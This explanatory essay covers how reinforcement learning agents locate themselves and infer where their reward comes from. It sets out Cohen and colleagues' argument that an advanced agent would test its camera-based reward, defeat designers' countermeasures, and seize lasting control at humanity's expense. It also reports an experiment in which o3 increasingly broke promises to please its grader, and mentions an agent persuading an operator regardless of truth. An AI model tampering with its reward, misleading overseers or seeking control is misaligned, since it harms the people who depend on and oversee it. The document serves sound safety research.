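Kosoy's physicalist agents are only theoretical, but researchers have trained many agents that learn from reward, and these also have to work out where they are and how their inputs relate to the world. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives an observation and a numerical reward after each one, and learns to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Most interesting environments are only partially observable, so a single observation doesn't reveal the whole state of the environment. Many agents therefore learn a world model, which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow each action.

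### Position as a belief over states

An agent that has a map but doesn't know its position can keep a belief, which gives each possible state $s$ a probability $b(s)$. After it takes action $a$ and observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives it a new belief:

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; P(o\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum calculates the probability of each new state from the old belief and the action. The factor in front then raises or lowers that probability according to how well the state predicts the observation.

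Suppose a robot starts in a corridor of 1,024 cells and could equally well be in any of them. Its uncertainty is $\log_2 1024$, or 10 bits, which is also the length of an index that picks out one cell. If 64 of the cells have a door and the robot sees one, 64 candidates remain, so its uncertainty falls by 4 bits to 6. Seeing a blank wall would remove only about a tenth of a bit, because the other 960 cells all have one. As the robot moves, the pattern of doors and walls usually narrows its position to a single cell. But if the second half of the corridor exactly repeats the first, one bit of uncertainty always remains. This matters only if something the robot needs, such as its charger, is in just one of the halves.

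The calculation assumes that the robot already knows the layout of the corridor and the probabilities $P(o\mid s')$, which are its bridge rule. An agent that starts without them must learn the laws, the bridge rule and its position from the same data. It can then use fewer bits for one of these by using more for another, as in the comparison of World A and World B.

### Reward as a second bridge rule

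A reinforcement learning agent's hypotheses have to predict rewards too. Each one needs a rule that translates states of the world into reward, and this acts as a second bridge rule:

$$L(\text{hypothesis}) = L(\text{world program}) + L(\text{bridge rule}) + L(\text{index}) + L(\text{reward rule})$$

A person who presses a button whenever a room is clean wants the agent to learn that clean rooms produce reward. But the reward reaches the agent through a button, a wire and a memory cell, so the same data also fit a rule that any one of these produces reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes tampering with the program that computes the reward from tampering with the information the program receives. It cites a real case from 1954, in which James Olds and Peter Milner stimulated the pleasure centers of rats' brains with an electrode.

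In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) asked what a very capable agent would conclude from such data. Cohen explained the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagined a magic box that correctly displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is relative to how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the computer gives that number to the agent as its reward.

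The reward equals the number on the box under the box hypothesis, and the number the camera sees under the camera hypothesis. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the camera is closer to the agent's computation. Both fit the data equally well as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. An agent could distinguish them by holding up paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the box hypothesis.

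A further test could refute the camera hypothesis and support one about the wire behind the camera, but each such test moves the agent's conclusion closer to its own computer. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent can never separate the message from what the message refers to. If the agent concludes that the act of sending the reward satisfied people, "no observation can refute that".

More data therefore don't help the designers here, although they do help with an ordinary bridge rule. With enough data, an agent learns how physics produces its camera images, as the designers want. But an agent that rejects the box hypothesis, which is the rule the designers intended, has also learned something true, because its reward comes from the camera.

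### How many bits would prevent the test

Whether the agent tests its reward depends on the prior probability of the camera hypothesis, which depends on its description length. Cohen gives a chess program as an example of a safe case. The hypothesis "I get reward when I win at chess" is far simpler than the hypothesis that a computer on a planet is running a chess game and producing rewards that someone could interfere with.

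The earlier figures give a rough idea of the gap. If the rules of chess take 2,000 bits, the chess hypothesis is about 34,000 bits shorter than the alternative, which needs 16,000 bits for physics on Hutter's lowest estimate, the 20,000 bits assumed for a bridge rule, and 111 bits for an index. But an agent that runs errands in the physical world needs physics, a bridge rule and an index anyway to predict what it sees, so the two reward rules differ only in the few bits each adds. The camera hypothesis might even be shorter, because the bridge rule already specifies the camera's location, while the box hypothesis must also describe a box.

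The value of a test also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Let $g$ be the extra reward per step that the agent could get by exploiting the camera hypothesis if it is true, $T$ the number of steps the agent cares about, and $c$ the reward it gives up to run the test. If the camera hypothesis is $d$ bits longer than the box hypothesis, its probability is roughly $2^{-d}$, and testing is worthwhile when

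$$d < \log_2\frac{gT}{c}$$

With $g = 0.5$, $c = 10$ and a million steps, the limit is about 15.6 bits. With a billion steps it is only 25.6 bits, because each doubling of the horizon adds one bit. The chess program is 34,000 bits short, so it would never run the test.

An interviewer suggested using this gap on purpose by having people occasionally cover the camera, then press a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that the camera hypothesis would still fit the rewards if it were changed slightly to predict the number the camera records whenever nobody has pressed the button. He thought that enough tricks of this kind might make the camera hypothesis so long that the agent ignores it, and he wanted people to investigate this. But a hypothesis about the memory cell where the computer stores valid rewards needs no exceptions, however many tricks the designers add.

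### From a piece of paper to a catastrophe

The full argument has six assumptions, and Cohen named ways in which most of them could fail.

| Assumption about an advanced agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do | A policy for one narrow task may not need to |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of tests | Cohen has designed an agent that doesn't |
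| The box hypothesis isn't far more probable at the start | It is for a chess program |
| Tests are cheap | They aren't for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some available plan would give it lasting control of its reward | A sealed room might rule this out |
| It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | Cohen considered this clear |

An agent that has accepted the camera hypothesis could hold up a paper with a 1 on it, but people would soon notice and switch the agent off. To collect the highest reward for the next million years, it would have to make sure that nobody could interfere. Cohen expected such an agent to keep using resources, for instance to build defenses against comets, even if this reduced the chance of failure only from one in a million to one in ten million. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and they would have to compete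 for it with an agent smarter than they are. In an article carried by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that people would probably not survive if a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind were deployed.

Other advanced agents might not help. If their designers also train them with rewards, one agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and Cohen saw no reason for the others to refuse.

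The interviewer also asked whether the reward rule matters to this conclusion, since an agent with any long-term goal has a reason to stop people from interfering. Cohen agreed that an agent convinced of the box hypothesis might seek power too. But the box measures how good the world is, so by assumption anything such an agent did to raise the number would be good. In Cohen's view, then, the agent seeks control because of its planning horizon, and the reward rule determines how it uses that control.

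### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in the post *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents generally do not try to maximize reward. Common training methods called policy gradients run the agent, then make the actions that preceded high reward more likely. The reward changes the network's weights, but the network need not receive it as an input. A network could therefore become very good at earning reward without a concept of it, just as people valued food and friends long before anyone discovered the brain's reward system. Turner later added that the post concerns only model-free policy gradients, which adjust the agent's behavior without using a learned world model for planning.

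A contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* replied that model-free and model-based methods can't be distinguished by whether they produce agents that optimize reward. A model-free method can produce a network that has learned to plan and may plan to get reward, while a model-based method can produce an agent that doesn't optimize reward.

Cohen's answer uses an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game finding out what counts as success, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. Any such observation reaches the agent through a physical channel that the agent could interfere with. Cohen doesn't mind whether people say that such an agent wants reward or that it wants a high score.

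One unsatisfied critic imagined a monk who refuses a drug because he knows it would feel better than any meditation and so would change what he cares about. Another described a player who wants only the score it would have earned without cheating. In training, where nobody cheats, this player behaves exactly like one that wants the highest score by any means. The choice is again between the box and the camera, and the outcome depends on which rule the training process favors. Cohen had made nearly the same point about chess, describing a program that "just wants to win" as one with an enormous built-in preference for the box hypothesis.

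People also seem to be a counterexample, since natural selection rewarded having descendants and few people try to maximize that number. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and tests each policy only in the real world, so it has had no time to adapt human behavior to sperm banks. An algorithm with a learned world model could correct such gaps much sooner by training an agent on situations that have never occurred.

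### An experiment on beliefs about the grader

The dispute is partly empirical. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested trained language models. A model that tries to get high scores from its grader (the process that scores its outputs) behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

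Researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers put these claims in training documents because a model that read them in its instructions might disbelieve them or recognize that it was being tested. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

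| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during reinforcement learning. Both versions came from a capabilities training run without safety training. The models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, while their choices between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests for reward raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 points to 86.

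One transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, closely resembles Cohen's example. A user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data show that the grader rewards even ones, and the model deliberately gives an even number.

These results count against the idea that reward only shapes habits, since the models' behavior depended on what they believed would earn it. They don't show that the models pursue reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking includes a model that pleases graders to protect some other goal. The late version didn't seize or alter anything that produces its reward. Because the researchers supplied the beliefs about the grader, the experiment doesn't show which reward rule a model would have judged more probable on its own, or whether description length would have affected that judgment.

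### A sealed room and a limit on memory

Three years before the magic box argument, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) described an agent that should have no reason to seek power. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any steps left in it earn a reward of zero. The agent tries to maximize only the current episode's reward, so it gains nothing from affecting the outside world, which it can do only after the episode ends.

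The reward rule causes a problem even here. The agent might suppose that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits past rewards as well as the intended one does.

Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by changing the prior. Each of the agent's world models is a Turing machine that works in two phases. During an episode, it can use only a tape of $\ell$ cells. Between episodes, it also has a tape of unlimited length. A model's weight is proportional to

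$$\beta^{\ell}$$

for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so every cell adds a penalty of $\log_2(1/\beta)$ bits. A model of the room alone can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and catch up afterwards. A model in which the reward depends on what the agent causes outside has to work out those effects before the episode is over, and this should take more memory. If it takes 1,000 more cells, the penalty is 1,000 bits with $\beta = 1/2$ and 10,000 bits with $\beta = 1/1024$. The speed prior's penalty on running time is much milder.

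Their main safety theorem is that, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches one. The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful model uses more memory during an episode than the true one. They also proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often.

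To support the memory assumption, the three researchers looked at programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, and found that memory use rose with the size of the environment. Their follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), plots the most memory-efficient of these above-median programs for each environment. It is unsurprising that larger systems take more memory to model, and this falls short of showing that every harmful model of a sealed room needs more memory than the true one. For instance, a simulator hypothesis could do most of its computing between episodes, when memory use is not counted.

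The guarantee also doesn't specify when it will hold. A small $\beta$ makes harmful models less probable but also slows learning. If an accurate model of the room needs a million cells and $\beta$ is $1/1024$, its prior probability starts about ten million bits below that of a crude model that needs almost none, and the agent will use cruder models until their mistakes make up the difference. Nobody can run the algorithm, since it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives. Cohen and his colleagues hoped that a practical system could use its features.

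The agent can still influence the operator, and it has an incentive to convince them whether or not it is correct. Cohen considers this tolerable because people can adjust a system that misleads one person in a room, but not one that has taken over the world. He is more nervous about relying on a short horizon alone. An agent that optimizes only for the next hour might find a plan that breaks the clock after an hour and a half, so that the clock never signals that the hour is over.

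Developers of language models use a different precaution: they penalize the agent, in bits, for departing from a base model that predicts what a person would write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) used algorithmic information theory to show that this penalty can fail when the base model is an ideal Bayesian predictor. Such a predictor never rules out a behavior that has a short description, and in situations unlike its data, it has little evidence of what a person would do. An agent might therefore adopt a simple policy that earns high reward. If that policy takes 50 bits to describe, the total penalty may not be much more than 50 bits. The researchers consider today's systems too weak to show this exact failure, but they trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found signs that the result may matter in practice.

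### Models that start from the agent's viewpoint

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, are among the best-known systems with a learned world model. A neural network keeps an internal state and updates it with each action and each new image. From that state it predicts the next input, the reward, and whether the episode will continue. The agent then trains inside the model by simulating sequences of actions and learning from the predicted rewards.

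A model of this kind has no explicit index, because all its training data are the agent's own inputs. It predicts the agent's next input without explicitly stating where the agent is, much like World B, which put the agent at the origin. But the bits that an index would have taken appear elsewhere.

Some of the bits needed to locate an agent appear as prediction error. Suppose each episode puts the agent in a random cell of the 1,024-cell corridor, and the doors and walls eventually reveal which one. Even a perfect model gives the actual sequence of observations a probability of only 1/1,024, so its total loss in every episode includes 10 bits for the location. A Solomonoff hypothesis about one continuous life, by contrast, has to specify its starting point only once.

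An agent also needs memory to locate itself. Two stretches of corridor that look alike can lead to different rooms, and the model can predict the right room only if its internal state still contains whatever distinguished them earlier. Without that information, the best it can do is give each room a probability of one half.

The amount of training data needed can grow too. A corridor of 1,024 cells, seen from four directions, has 4,096 views. An agent with a map and a rule for drawing views could work out how a cell looks from a direction it has never seen. A model that only connects one view to the next may need training on many more of the views, though a large network might learn something close to a map and so need fewer.

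Dreamer's reward predictor is a rule learned by fitting the rewards the agent received. If the box and the camera always agreed during training, the data don't determine which of them the predictor tracks.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network builds a map without being instructed to. The agents could not see, and their only sensor measured their own movement. Each agent started at a random spot in a virtual copy of a real house and had to reach a point given relative to that spot, such as 5 meters north and 2 meters west. It could move forward 25 centimeters, turn 10 degrees or stop, and had 2,000 steps to get within 20 centimeters of the target. The network was a standard one with a general-purpose memory, and its reward depended only on approaching and reaching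 the goal.

The researchers tested the agents in houses outside the training set. They compared the agents' results with published results for an agent that had a depth camera, and with those of Bug, a simple wall-following method that used an oracle to choose whether to turn left or right at each wall. Path efficiency compares the agent's route with the shortest one and counts failures as zero.

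| Agent | Reached the goal | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-follower with an oracle | 100% | 46.0% |
| Depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

Without memory, the blind agent almost never succeeded. When the researchers limited it to its most recent observations, its performance improved as they allowed it more, up to about 1,000 observations, or roughly 89 meters of travel. Agents trained with a memory of 256 steps still did worse than those with no limit.

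A simple classifier could tell from the agent's memory, with 98 percent accuracy, whether its last action had caused a collision, although the agent had no collision sensor. Ten of the network's 3,072 memory units were enough for 96 percent accuracy. The researchers could also decode maps of the free space in a house from an agent's memory. They also copied the memory of an agent that had finished its journey into a second agent at the same starting point. The second agent did far better than it would have without the copied memory, and it took shortcuts that left out the first one's detours, because the memory had kept what mattered for reaching the goal and lost most of the rest of the route.

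A movement sensor always gave the agents their exact distance and direction from their starting point, so they didn't have to work out their position from nothing. But the starting point changed with every episode, and the sensor didn't reveal where in the house it was. In a house 10 meters square, specifying a position to the nearest 25 centimeters and a heading to the nearest 10 degrees takes about 16 bits, and the sensor provided none of them. The agent had to discover the walls and record them relative to its start.

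Wijmans and colleagues also trained another agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, so that its sensor readings specified its place in the building. It memorized the shortest paths and succeeded every time in that house, but failed every time in new ones. Because the coordinates stayed fixed, the agent could store the house's layout in its weights and never needed to learn how to explore.

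### What a capable agent has to know

Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals nearly as well as possible must contain an accurate model of its environment. The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. For example, pulling a lever might open a gate with some unknown probability. The agent can choose to aim for the gate opening at most $r$ times in 100 pulls or more than $r$ times, and its first move reveals its choice. If it changes its choice when $r$ is around 30, it is acting as if the probability is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete set of probabilities, which become more accurate as the agent gets closer to optimal and the goals involve more steps.

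The result applies to agents trained by any method, and Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning how its world works. They point out that the result doesn't establish whether the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem concerns environments in which the agent observes the full state at every step, so the agent always knows which cell of the corridor it is in and has no self-location problem to solve. Self-location takes work only when the agent can't observe the full state, and an agent that can't tell two corridors apart could fail at many goals even with a perfect map of both.

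### Gradient descent and short programs

Modern agents get nearly all their beliefs from gradient descent, which starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error. It doesn't sample from the Solomonoff prior, which weights whole programs by their length. A network also performs a fixed number of operations at each step, so it can't simulate a universe from the beginning and read off what one camera records. It could at most reason abstractly about such simulations, like the fast reasoners that cause problems for the speed prior.

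Networks often learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so the theory has some relevance to them. But what counts as simple depends on the network's architecture and training, which take the place of the universal machine. If changing the machine can reverse a lead of 5 or 20 bits, changing the architecture presumably can too. A lead of thousands of bits, like the chess program's, is more likely to survive.

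The experiments with blind agents confirm that training on reward alone can lead a network to store a map of its surroundings, and that the network fails if it lacks the memory to store one. The o3 experiments confirm that more training can make a model follow its grader over its developers when the two conflict. Neither set of experiments tested whether an extra bit halves a hypothesis's influence, whether a long index leads an agent to favor clumsier laws, or whether an agent will test its own reward channel and then take control of it.

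The effect of the index would be fairly easy to test on a small scale. Researchers could train many networks on readings that fit both World A and World B, then count how many make World B's prediction at the first reading where the two worlds differ. They could repeat this with larger versions of World A. If the networks behaved like the Solomonoff prior, the odds in favor of World B would double each time World A doubled in size. If they learned only how one reading follows another, the size of World A might make no difference.
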